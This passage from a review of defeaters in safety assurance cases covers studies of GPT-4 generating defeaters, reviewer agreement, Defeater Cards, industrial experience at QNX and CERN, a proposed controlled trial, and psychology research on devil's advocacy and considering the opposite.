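In a second study, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo nine fragments of argument without their defeaters. Eight came from the CERN case and one from the air traffic control argument about duplicate aircraft codes. Some prompts included a worked example about a light with a possibly defective bulb, and some included a description of the system. The researchers measured how similar the model's defeaters were to the originals,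 and two assessors rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were.

| Worked example | System description | Similarity to the human list (maximum 1) | Reasonableness (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Yes | No | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| No | Yes | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The worked example on its own gave the best results, though the assessors still found those defeaters only moderately reasonable. In the first two rows, the similarity scores are almost identical, but the assessors considered one set of defeaters close to worthless and the other fairly sensible, so a similarity score is a poor substitute for asking someone who understands the system.

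### Asking the people who built the cases

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, the CERN argument and one about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The cases' developers confirmed that 25% of the defeaters were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

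Each defeater had three parts: what the flaw was, where it was in the argument and why it mattered. Two reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or didn't meet the requirements, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater for CERN was that the system relied entirely on its beam loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss of particles. It scored 2 for both "what" and "where" because it named the monitors and the affected claim, but only 1 for "why" because the only reason given was that the monitors might fail.

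In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk about the same project, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts. Only about 5% contained irreparable hallucinations, such as complete irrelevance. The developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters, so at least half of the fully specific ones went unconfirmed.

The talk also described a study in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of its suggestions to their cases and found it especially useful as a check after making a first attempt themselves. People and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, about 23% and 30% respectively. Eight people are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that the model did more than repeat what engineers already had in mind.

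Viger argues that a hallucinated defeater is fairly harmless because it creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This is true of a single defeater, but engineers who reject two suggestions out of three may get used to rejecting them and dismiss a real problem. Bloomfield also warns that too many defeaters can obscure the key issues.

### How far reviewers agree

The scores show how hard it is to judge a defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed them using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two reviewers agree than they would by chance:

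kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The reviewers' kappas were mostly low.

| Case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| CERN | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

The reviewers gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%, so the negative kappa doesn't mean they held opposite views. One reviewer gave the top score to 55 defeaters and the other gave it to 50. Two people assigning scores at random in these proportions would agree about 57% of the time, and kappa is negative because 56% is slightly below that. If the reviewers had used all three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 56% would have given a kappa of about 0.34. When most ratings are the same, kappa can be low even if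 reviewers often agree.

The reviewers still disagreed about 33 defeaters, so skewed ratings don't explain everything. Each reviewer gave a score of 0 only once, so nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reason was specific or generic. Clearer definitions might resolve some of them. The raters in *CoDefeater* reached a kappa of 0.81, but their task was easier because they only had to decide whether a defeater matched one on a list.

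Rohlinger and colleagues then built a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to score defeaters automatically. They trained it almost entirely on defeaters the two reviewers agreed on, 32 for cruise control and 42 for CERN, and tested it on ones the reviewers disagreed on. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

This figure is hard to interpret because a disputed defeater has no agreed correct score. If one reviewer says "generic" and the other says "specific", either answer from the classifier matches one of them. When compared with one reviewer at a time, the same classifier had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top "why" score to 40 of the 42 disputed cruise control defeaters and 46 of the 50 for CERN, so it labelled almost all of them "specific".

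Rohlinger and colleagues also say that the classifier improved agreement by about 40%. Their baseline is the two reviewers' agreement on the disputed defeaters, which was bound to be very low because the researchers had selected them for the reviewers' disagreement. On the "why" scores, the classifier's kappa with each reviewer was between −0.09 and 0.10.

A classifier like this could apply one standard consistently to thousands of defeaters. Testing it on agreed ratings held out from training would show whether it can reproduce clear judgements, but not which of two disagreeing experts is right or whether a well-worded defeater is true.

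### NASA's objections

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined 14 works, six of which proposed using language models to generate defeaters. They concluded that the studies had not shown the models to be effective.

One objection is that the models may have seen the answers during training, since the test cases came from papers published before that training ended. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues accept this possibility for their nine fragments, although they hoped that converting the diagrams into a special text format would reduce the problem. The objection is weaker against the later user study, where practitioners developed cases instead of comparing the output with a published list. A convincing test would use private cases or ones written after the model's training.

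Graydon and Lehman also object that matching a human list doesn't show that a model is useful. The similarity scores for GPT-4 Turbo support this objection. The developers confirmed 25% of defeaters and the practitioners adopted 32%, which is better evidence of usefulness because people who knew the system decided that the doubts were worth recording. But neither figure shows that a defeater led anyone to improve a system. Graydon and Lehman want researchers to compare models with other ways of helping people, such as giving them a checklist of defeaters. The taxonomy would be an obvious choice for that checklist, but none of these studies makes the comparison.

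Their third objection is that many published "defeaters" are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a safety analysis should find anyway. Engineers already have methods for finding such failures. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. In failure modes and effects analysis, they ask of each component what would happen if it failed. Gohar and colleagues reply that defeaters are different because they target weaknesses in the argument.

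That reply fits the purpose of defeaters better than it fits the published examples. The nine fragments in the second GPT-4 Turbo study contain 20 human-written defeaters, and all of them describe something going wrong in the system or its operation, such as a magnet losing its power supply or a signal arriving too late. None concerns the quality of a test. Reproducing this list perfectly would therefore complete part of a hazard analysis without identifying any flaw in the evidence.

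Bloomfield's experiment gave different results. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to extract the claims from a report on HARDENS, a project that built a demonstration shutdown system for nuclear reactors, and to identify defeaters. Both raised doubts about the accuracy of the formal specifications and the soundness of the verification tools. They also suggested that links between documents might be missing or wrong, and that the mathematical models might be too abstract to reveal real defects. Hazard analysis is less likely to find problems like these.

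The overlap with hazard analysis is therefore a fault of many examples, but not of defeaters in general. A team that has a good hazard analysis should focus its search for defeaters mainly on the evidence and the reasoning, including the possibility that the hazard analysis missed something. A defeater search that only lists component failures duplicates existing work and may do it less systematically.

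Graydon and Lehman's broader concern is that thinking is the hard part of writing a safety case. If a model supplies the defeaters, people have to supervise it, and nobody knows how well they do that. Bloomfield found that comparing the two lists helped his understanding, but that using the models could displace real thought and was "somewhat addictive". Neither list contained the defeater he judged most important, although its general class appeared. This is one expert's experience with one report, but a count of matches would hide this kind of failure.

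Published measurements are well behind the technology. Rohlinger and colleagues' 2026 paper still analyses GPT-4's output, and Bloomfield's test was not scored in the way Viger and colleagues used. Newer models may well find better defeaters, but that wouldn't show whether people who use these models understand their own systems better.

### Recording a defeater

A defeater recorded only as "Unless the sensors disagree" is little use to someone reading it two years later. *Defeater Cards* proposes a form that also records the background. The form's 16 criteria come from 46 papers, some of them about documenting AI models and software requirements. They cover where a defeater came from, who examined it, why it matters, how well the response works and how the discussion about it went. The form arranges this information under six questions.

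The paper's two case studies are a DNA circuit with possible uses in drug delivery and a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The circuit's defeater is that changes in chemical concentration could upset the timing of its reactions. The table shows a shortened version of the drone's card.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | BVLOS-DF-01, version 1.0, March 2025. Type: evidence validity. Status: open |
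| What? | The claim is that the drone reliably detects and classifies all nearby airborne hazards. The defeater is that its radar, camera and radio receiver can disagree, so that it switches between "avoid" and "ignore" |
| Why? | The argument assumes that combining sensors makes detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. Severity is moderate to high, because the drone was slow to take evasive action in two of eight test flights |
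| Who? | People with expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation, without automated tools |
| When? | In glare or partial cloud. The problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where? | The software that combines the sensor readings, during daytime flights in mixed visibility |
| How? | Stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Some drones can't do this, and a risk of missing another aircraft remains, so the drone also needs cautious alerts and emergency procedures |

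The card is much more useful than the defeater alone because it shows reviewers that the case relies on several sensors as a safeguard when they may all be wrong together, and that the proposed solution leaves some of the risk in place.

The form also lets a reviewer notice problems in the entries. According to the full card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a two-second limit, but a delay can exceed 1.5 seconds and still be within that limit. The card gives no explanation of how two of eight flights relate to 15% of 100 missions. Moving the camera away from the sun deals with glare, but not with the radar clutter or poor calibration that the card also mentions. The form doesn't prevent such mistakes, but without it they might have stayed in somebody's head or in an email.

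Filling in a card takes time, and a large case may have hundreds of defeaters, so teams will probably want to reserve full cards for the serious ones. *Defeater Cards* concedes that people can still choose or omit defeaters to make a case look robust, and a neat card can make a token defeater look more impressive. The group has published 12 more cards covering seven systems, but has not yet studied how other people use them.

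### When to stop searching

No search can prove that a list of defeaters is complete, so a team needs some other reason to stop. Bloomfield borrowed an idea from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ defeaters, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

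If one search finds 20 defeaters, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 60. Together the searches have found 40, so about 20 remain to be found. Bloomfield compared the lists from ChatGPT and Gemini this way, leaving out security and doubts about the assurance case itself. From 40 defeaters, he estimated a total of about 70. From the 20 most important, the "fat fish", he estimated a total of about 30.

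He called these figures speculative and not meaningful in themselves, with good reason. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but two language models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they will tend to find the same obvious defeaters and miss the same obscure ones. If this raises the overlap in the example from 10 to 15, the estimated total falls from 60 to 40. In that case the searches have found 35 different defeaters, so only five seem to remain, and the team stops too early. The estimate also depends on whether a general doubt about abstract models and a specific doubt about one model count as the same defeater.

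The method is better at showing that a list of defeaters is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If two searches find few of the same defeaters, there are probably many more to find. If they find mostly the same ones, the team should ask a different kind of person, such as a maintenance engineer or an operator, to search before concluding that the list is nearly complete.

The effect of the latest defeaters on the case is probably a better guide to when to stop searching than the total number found. If the last few only led the authors to reword some claims, the team may learn more from further tests of the system than from looking for more defeaters. If one of them forced a redesign, it is too early to stop, however long the list is. A system that could kill many people justifies a longer search than one that could only cause inconvenience.

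A decision to stop also applies only to the system and conditions the team considered. One of the 16 criteria for Defeater Cards is to record what should make people revisit a defeater. For the drone, that could be a new camera, a change to the software that combines sensor readings, or a plan to start flying at night.

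## What industrial use has shown

There is little public evidence on whether searching for defeaters has found problems that an ordinary safety case would have missed. Most of it comes from one software company, one particle accelerator and one consultancy.

### Seven cases at QNX

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes six assurance cases that BlackBerry QNX prepared between 2010 and 2016 for the operating system it sells for cars and other safety-critical products. QNX wrote each argument twice, once in GSN because external auditors expected that format, and once as a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors. QNX obtained certificates against IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and from 2013 also against the most demanding level of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles.

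For the 2018 certification, QNX added the SEI method to its GSN diagrams. The engineers recorded rebutting, undermining and undercutting doubts and tried to eliminate them all. They found more than twenty procedural and technical problems that the earlier cases had missed.

QNX fixed the trivial problems immediately. Others needed slower changes to working practices, and for these it sent thirteen concession requests to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it doesn't comply with a particular paragraph of the standard, explains how it will fix this and promises regular progress reports. A company has little reason to make thirteen such admissions unless it believes the problems are real, so the requests are better evidence than the total of twenty.

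### Turning the question round

One of the problems concerned static analysis. QNX's programmers must publish static analysis results with each code change they submit for review. If the tool issues a new warning, they must declare and justify it, and someone must give an extra approval before the change is merged.

For the GSN and Bayesian cases, the authors had always asked whether programmers were following this process. The programmers said they were, and an audit of some randomly chosen reviews was consistent with this. In 2018, the authors asked instead whether anyone could think of an occasion when programmers had not followed it, and some could. If a reviewer asked for changes, the programmer had to resubmit the code, sometimes several times, and didn't always publish new results with the later versions. The published results could therefore describe different code from the version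 QNX finally accepted.

In the earlier years, "yes" had been an honest answer to the original question, because the programmers generally followed the process. Some of them had worried about the gap for a while, but it seemed too minor to report as a safety problem, and nobody had asked them anything that would bring it up.

Another problem was with a document that QNX periodically sends its customers, which lists bugs that might affect safety and ways to work around them. The engineers deliberately doubted that the document was complete, accurate and on time. They couldn't immediately eliminate the doubt about timing, and when they investigated, they found that QNX had not always kept to its regular cycle. The company now measures timeliness in its quarterly quality reviews.

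Hobbs's remaining example is about fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors to see how the core of the operating system handles them. The engineers could not eliminate the doubt that these errors might differ from the random ones in the field, so QNX has taken steps to make the tests more realistic. This is an undercutting defeater, like the doubt about whether the people who tried the keypad were typical users. The engineers found it by asking what their evidence could fail to show, whereas the static analysis problem was found because a worried programmer finally got the chance to speak.

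### What else changed at QNX

Hobbs acknowledges that audits could have found all three of these problems without the new method, but points out that they didn't. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how much the method contributed. Nobody prepared a conventional case for the 2018 certification to see what it would find. Hobbs also doesn't say how many problems each of the six earlier cases uncovered, so there is no baseline for the figure of twenty. Some of the problems may have arisen after 2016, although the programmers' long-standing worry suggests that at least one was older.

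QNX also changed how it interviewed its staff. Interviewers began asking, "Can you think of an occasion when this didn't happen?", and Hobbs credits that question with much of the benefit. If most of the benefit did come from the question, a company could get it by training its auditors to ask it, without drawing any defeaters. But people at QNX had been free to ask it for years, and they started when they adopted a method that gave them boxes to fill with reasons for doubt.

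QNX's earlier cases used a Bayesian method that Hobbs had helped to develop. It already let engineers express doubt, even as a number, but the problems persisted. A notation for doubt was therefore not enough, and the improvement more likely came from requiring engineers to look for specific doubts.

Hobbs is an enthusiastic user of the new method, and the report is only four pages long. Hobbs doesn't say how serious the twenty problems were, and none of the examples is a flaw in the operating system's design or code, although Hobbs mentions that inverting the question revealed some of those too. The change also saved QNX work, because a single case now satisfied both the auditors and its own engineers, and that could have made it attractive whatever its effect on safety. But self-promotion is a less convincing explanation for the favorable report, because Hobbs was reporting the failure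 of a method that carried Hobbs's own name.

The earlier experiment by Hobbs tested whether notation affects an argument's structure. In the QNX report, Hobbs cites it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. But structure is only an indirect measure of bias. Two arguments can have different structures and cover the same hazards, so a difference in structure wouldn't show that users of one notation overlook more problems.

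### The Large Hadron Collider

The CERN case is much easier to check than the QNX one because its developers published the whole argument. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, gives the argument's size as 509 nodes, and a later paper by Viger and colleagues gives it as 506. Both counts include 105 defeaters.

The three engineers and the doctoral student spent about two weeks collecting and reading the 12 public documents and seven weeks building the argument. Each wrote the branch for one part of the protection system, such as the monitors that detect stray particles or the equipment that diverts the beam into a block of graphite. Five other engineers then spent two weeks reviewing the argument.

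Defeaters helped connect these branches. One claim was that the beam-dumping equipment could safely absorb stray particles. There was good evidence of how much heat the absorbers could take, but it applied only if the particles in the beam had their normal density, which the dumping equipment doesn't control. The developers recorded this as a defeater and resolved it with an argument from the branch on the monitors. They made six such links between branches, all underneath defeaters. Four people who each know one part of a system could easily miss such problems, and the developers came to focus their meetings on the defeaters they couldn't resolve within a single branch.

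The team also sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the sorted list and the argument. The table shows the numbers before and after their review.

| How the public documents treat the defeater | Before CERN's review | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Describe it and the measures against it precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Describe it, but the measures are not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
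| Address the risk without describing it explicitly | 24 | 14 |
| Do not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| Leave it as an unmitigated risk | 9 | 7 |
| The defeater is not a significant risk | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 105 |

The experts moved 27 defeaters, all into the top two rows. They explained safeguards the team hadn't understood or pointed to public papers it hadn't read. CERN already knew about 94 of the 104 defeaters the experts considered relevant. This isn't surprising, since the machine had been running for years and the team had learned about it from CERN's own publications.

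### Ten defeaters missing from the documents

The main result is the other ten, which are the seven unmitigated risks and the three that the documents didn't explore. CERN's experts confirmed that all ten were relevant, and Viger and colleagues conclude that writing the case helped the team identify real doubts about the system.

It is less clear whether CERN learned anything from them. Millet and colleagues had described the ten defeaters as unmitigated risks in the protection system. Viger and colleagues claim only that the public documents they used didn't describe them in detail. CERN has extensive internal documentation and many experienced staff, so the people who run the machine could already be familiar with a doubt that is missing from 12 public documents. Neither paper reports that CERN changed the machine because of the defeaters. The team also used the argument to propose performance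 indicators for the system, and CERN replied that it was already tracking the corresponding measurements.

Viger and colleagues also calculate precision, the share of the team's defeaters that were relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant defeaters that the team found:

precision = 102 / (102 + 0) = 1

recall = 102 / (102 + 6) = 0.94

The team considered 102 defeaters relevant, and CERN agreed about all of them. Of the six misses, one was a defeater that CERN added, about the monitors processing the beam's energy incorrectly. Three were statements that the team had written as claims and CERN turned into defeaters. The last two were among the three doubts that the team had dismissed as irrelevant, though CERN already had measures against both.

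These scores are less impressive than they look. A defeater counted as correct if it was relevant, even when CERN had dealt with it long ago, so a list of well-known failure modes would also have perfect precision. Recall depends on how many other defeaters exist, but the calculation includes only those that three reviewers noticed. If there were another 20 that nobody thought of, recall would be 102/128, or about 0.80. Viger and colleagues expect both figures to be lower for a system that is less mature and less well documented.

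The study was also not very independent. The three CERN experts who judged the list are co-authors of the paper. Critical Systems Labs, which employs most of the other authors, sells advice on safety cases and developed Socrates, the software the team used. Millet and colleagues say that the engineers who wrote the case had no prior knowledge of the protection system, but these engineers could draw on their firm's earlier audits. In one of these audits, Critical Systems Labs (2011) called the beam loss monitors a single point of failure, meaning their failure alone could lead to catastrophic damage. The team's findings therefore can't all be credited to the new method.

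### What the CERN case cost

The case took 91.9 working days, including time spent studying the system. Viger and colleagues call this negligible compared with the ten years spent building the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection system, but almost any document would seem negligible by that comparison. A safety manager is more likely to ask what else the same engineers could have done in 92 days, such as further hazard analysis or more testing, and the study did not compare the case with these alternatives.

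The team spent about nine working days for each of the ten defeaters missing from the documents. It produced between five and six nodes a day, so a case with 5,000 nodes would take roughly 900 working days at that rate, although engineers who already knew their system would be faster. These figures don't include the time CERN's experts spent reviewing. Expert time might be the scarcest resource at a company where only a few people understand the whole product.

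What the project can show is also limited because the team wrote its case for a finished machine, too late for its doubts to influence the original design. Viger and colleagues think a retrospective case is still valuable for preserving knowledge when staff retire or change jobs. But they recommend the standard practice of writing the case during development, because the developers' reasoning is still fresh.

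### Seven other systems and a delayed deployment

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs reported in 2020 on using eliminative argumentation for seven industrial systems. According to a summary by Viger and colleagues, four of the assurance cases were for cars and had between 149 and 513 nodes, two were for railways and had 40 and 95 nodes, and one was for an industrial control system and had 14. Diemert and Joyce found the method easy to learn and reported that it increased confidence in the cases and helped with independent safety assessment.

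These seven systems show that engineers in several industries can use the method on real projects, including large ones. They are weaker evidence that the method works, because Diemert and Joyce didn't publish the complete cases and presented their lessons informally. Greater confidence is also an improvement only if it is justified, and the people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case were wrongly confident.

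In a footnote to *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert recalls at least one project in which doubts raised while preparing an eliminative argument delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. This result is more telling because the doubts changed a decision, which is the sort of effect the method's supporters hope for. Diemert doesn't name the infrastructure or describe the doubts, so readers can't judge whether the delay was necessary or whether an ordinary review would also have caused it.

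Millet and colleagues say that residual doubts have also helped them explain sources of risk to managers, regulators and customers. An author who can admit doubts openly has less reason to hide them, but a customer might use a list of them as a reason to buy something else. None of these reports records how often that happens.

### What practitioners say

The accounts from QNX and Critical Systems Labs come from people who chose the method and liked it. For a 2024 study, Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases how they gain confidence in them. The interviewees' most common ways of judging confidence were peer review, defeaters and comparison with a checklist.

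The interviewees preferred methods like these to numerical ones, but they questioned whether the methods could be trusted. Other obstacles they described included extra work, a lack of guidance, and results that were subjective or hard to interpret. They were discussing confidence methods in general, so not all of these complaints apply to defeaters. Extra work and subjectivity clearly do, given the 92 days at CERN and the reviewers who disagreed about whether a defeater's reason was specific or generic.

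Diemert later used the interviews to draw up requirements for Certus. It had to support defeaters, produce results that people can interpret, keep the effort as low as reasonably practicable, and provide a rule for when to stop. The last requirement suggests that practitioners feel the lack of such a rule as much as theorists do.

With 19 interviewees, a difference of two or three people between methods means very little. People who agree to talk about confidence in assurance cases are probably more interested in the subject than most engineers, and Diemert works for a firm that uses and promotes defeaters. "Using defeaters" can also mean anything from building a full eliminative argument to writing a few objections in the margin. *Defeater Cards*, published two years after the interviews, still describes the practice as largely ad hoc and poorly documented.

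### The missing trial

At QNX, a team using a new approach found problems that the older approach had missed six times, but a before-and-after report can't separate the effect of the new approach from the effects of everything else that changed. A case study like CERN's describes in detail the work, its cost and the doubts it produces, but doesn't show what the same people would have found by other means. Interviews show what practitioners do and what puts them off, but a method's popularity doesn't show that it makes systems safer.

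A controlled trial could answer the question these studies leave open. Accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome, so the organisers would have to count something else, such as how many planted flaws are found.

The organisers might give every team the same system description, test reports and number of hours. They could hide 20 flaws in the material, including a missing hazard, a test of the wrong software version and a simulation that leaves out a dangerous condition. They would assign teams at random to three groups. Teams in the first group would write an ordinary safety case, those in the second would do the same but ask the inverted question about every process and piece of evidence, and those in the third would write a full eliminative argument. Assessors who didn't know which method each team had used would count the flaws found and the false alarms.

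The middle group matters because of QNX. If it did as well as the group using the full method, companies could skip the diagrams.

Such a trial would need many teams. Suppose that teams using the ordinary method find eight of the 20 flaws on average, with a standard deviation of three, and that the full method raises the average to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 17 teams in each of its two groups. If every team spent as long as the one at CERN, those 34 teams would use more than 3,100 working days, or about 14 years of one person's time. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about four times as many teams. The trial would therefore have to use a much smaller system, perhaps one that a team can analyse in two or three days, and its results might not apply to a case with thousands of nodes.

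A laboratory trial would also miss the kind of problem QNX found in its static analysis process. The programmers already knew about that gap and needed a reason to mention it, but volunteers new to the documents would have no such knowledge to share. To study this effect, a company with many similar products could randomly assign some of its teams to use defeaters in their next certification, and have the same auditors count the problems each team finds. QNX certified one product seven times in eight years, so a larger company could collect useful data fairly quickly.

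Either trial could add a group that writes an ordinary safety case and then gives it to a separate critic. Laboratory studies of dissent have tested such critics, but on business decisions and other group tasks rather than safety cases.

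## Defeaters in the case compared with a separate devil's advocate

Psychologists and management researchers have tested many parts of both arrangements, but on quiz questions, damages awards, business strategies and project plans rather than safety cases. In some experiments, an assigned critic joined a group. In others, people listed reasons against their own answers or rated evidence against several rival explanations. None of the experiments described here compared authors who write defeaters with a separate critic, so any comparison of the two arrangements is partly inference.

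### Assigned critics

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587. Its holder argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, recounts this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) and notes that the advocate was only one safeguard in a process that could take centuries. The Church dropped the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her, and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

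Management researchers turned the idea into devil's advocacy, a technique for group decisions. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the critics also propose a rival plan. Researchers usually compare these techniques with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees, or with an "expert" approach, in which the group receives a recommendation that nobody is assigned to criticize.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in the laboratory. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than consensus groups did, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry,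 Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found a similar trade-off among middle managers, who made better decisions with the two conflict methods but accepted those decisions less readily. Lower acceptance would be a problem in safety work, where the engineers who receive the criticism also have to act on it.

Part of the benefit seems to come from knowledge the group already has. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict technique made significantly better recommendations than their own members did on average, while consensus groups did not. In an industrial example, QNX's programmers knew about a gap in their process but had no occasion to mention it.

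Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, but that dialectical inquiry had no overall advantage over the expert approach. Fjermestad's (2019) review, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in 50 years. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, whereas the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. This difference could come from the participants, since most of the experimental groups were students and most of the people in the field studies were practising managers, or from the looser controls of a case study.

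The split matters to anyone considering commissioning a counter-case, because a counter-case requires a complete argument of its own and so resembles dialectical inquiry more than simple criticism. This evidence does not show whether the extra work would be worthwhile.

### Role-play and real disagreement

Nemeth had doubted for years that an assigned critic could have the effect of a real dissenter. In 1998, she and three graduate students began to test this. Participants sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose compensation from eight bands, running from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance.

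In one condition, all the others agreed with the participant. In another, one of them argued for high compensation and apparently meant it. In a third, the same person made identical arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter thought about both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. The exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves they had been right.

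Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, then each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections each time. In one version the accomplice posed as a sincere dissenter. In the other three the accomplice was an assigned devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to oppose the script, or known to match it.

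Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Even an advocate who openly believed the arguments had no significant effect once the group knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat an assigned critic as an actor whose mind they can't change, so they have less reason to engage with what the critic says.

She reports the direction of the effects in the two experiments but not their size, and she is a committed advocate of authentic dissent. The finding has some independent support. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups had members who already disagreed, others did not, and some used a devil's advocate. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they favour. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's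 advocacy did, partly through its effect on confidence.

The two can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined whether groups of three, allocating money over several rounds, would persist with a losing choice. Groups were less likely to do so when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. A formal devil's advocate may therefore be most useful for bringing out doubts that someone in the group already holds.

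Playing devil's advocate is also unpleasant. According to Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?*, Jamieson and colleagues found in 2014 that people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their self-esteem and sense of belonging. They responded by being too conciliatory towards the people they were supposed to attack.

These results apply only partly to safety cases. Nemeth's experiments kept the critic's words identical to isolate the effect of sincerity, so they left out one of the main reasons for appointing a critic, which is that the critic might find a problem. If a devil's advocate discovers that engineers tested the wrong version of the software, that finding is true whether or not the critic was sincere. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that depend on judgement, such as whether a list of hazards is long enough, because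 colleagues can dismiss those without contradicting any facts.

### Arguing against oneself

Authors who write defeaters have to argue against claims they want to establish. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, studied a simple version of this task with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. People are usually overconfident on such tests. In earlier studies, about 20% of the answers they called certain were wrong.

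In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions in the normal way. They then answered ten more, but before choosing each answer they filled in a table of reasons for and against both options. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better when they used the table, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave a probability of 0.9 or more.

In the second experiment, 200 volunteers first answered some questions normally. For the rest, they chose an answer and then, depending on their group, wrote down the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Only the group that wrote contradicting reasons improved significantly. Writing supporting reasons made no difference, which suggests that people think of these anyway.

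The effect was modest. Koriat and colleagues based their calibration score on the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Across all three groups, the score fell from about 0.015 to about 0.011, which means the typical gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to between 10 and 11. This average understates the benefit of writing contradicting reasons, because it includes the people who wrote supporting reasons and didn't improve.

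Many people found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 who had to do so, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of them. People who had to give one reason of each kind improved slightly, but not significantly, and many of their contradicting reasons merely qualified the supporting one. An author who has just written a claim and attached a test report is in a similar position, and may write a defeater that raises a minor objection to the report instead of one that threatens the claim.

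That supports the SEI advice to list the defeaters before looking for evidence, and it is a warning for users of Assurance 2.0, who start with a positive argument. But the table in the first experiment also required reasons on both sides, and it worked well. Its users wrote their reasons before committing to an answer, and they wrote as many as they could. Either difference might explain the better result.

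Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, compared two instructions given to people with strong views about the death penalty. The participants read two studies with opposite conclusions. Those asked to be as unbiased as possible still rated the study they agreed with more highly. The bias largely disappeared among those asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. A safety engineer can ask this about any piece of evidence. If these 50 tests had shown the system failing, would the team have accepted them as a fair trial or objected to the test conditions?

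Thinking about possible failure doesn't always improve people's predictions. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) describes a study in which lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. Some also had to give reasons why they might not, but this didn't make their predictions better calibrated. Like the author of a safety case, these lawyers were experts judging work in which they had a stake, so they are a closer comparison than students answering quiz questions.

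### Premortems

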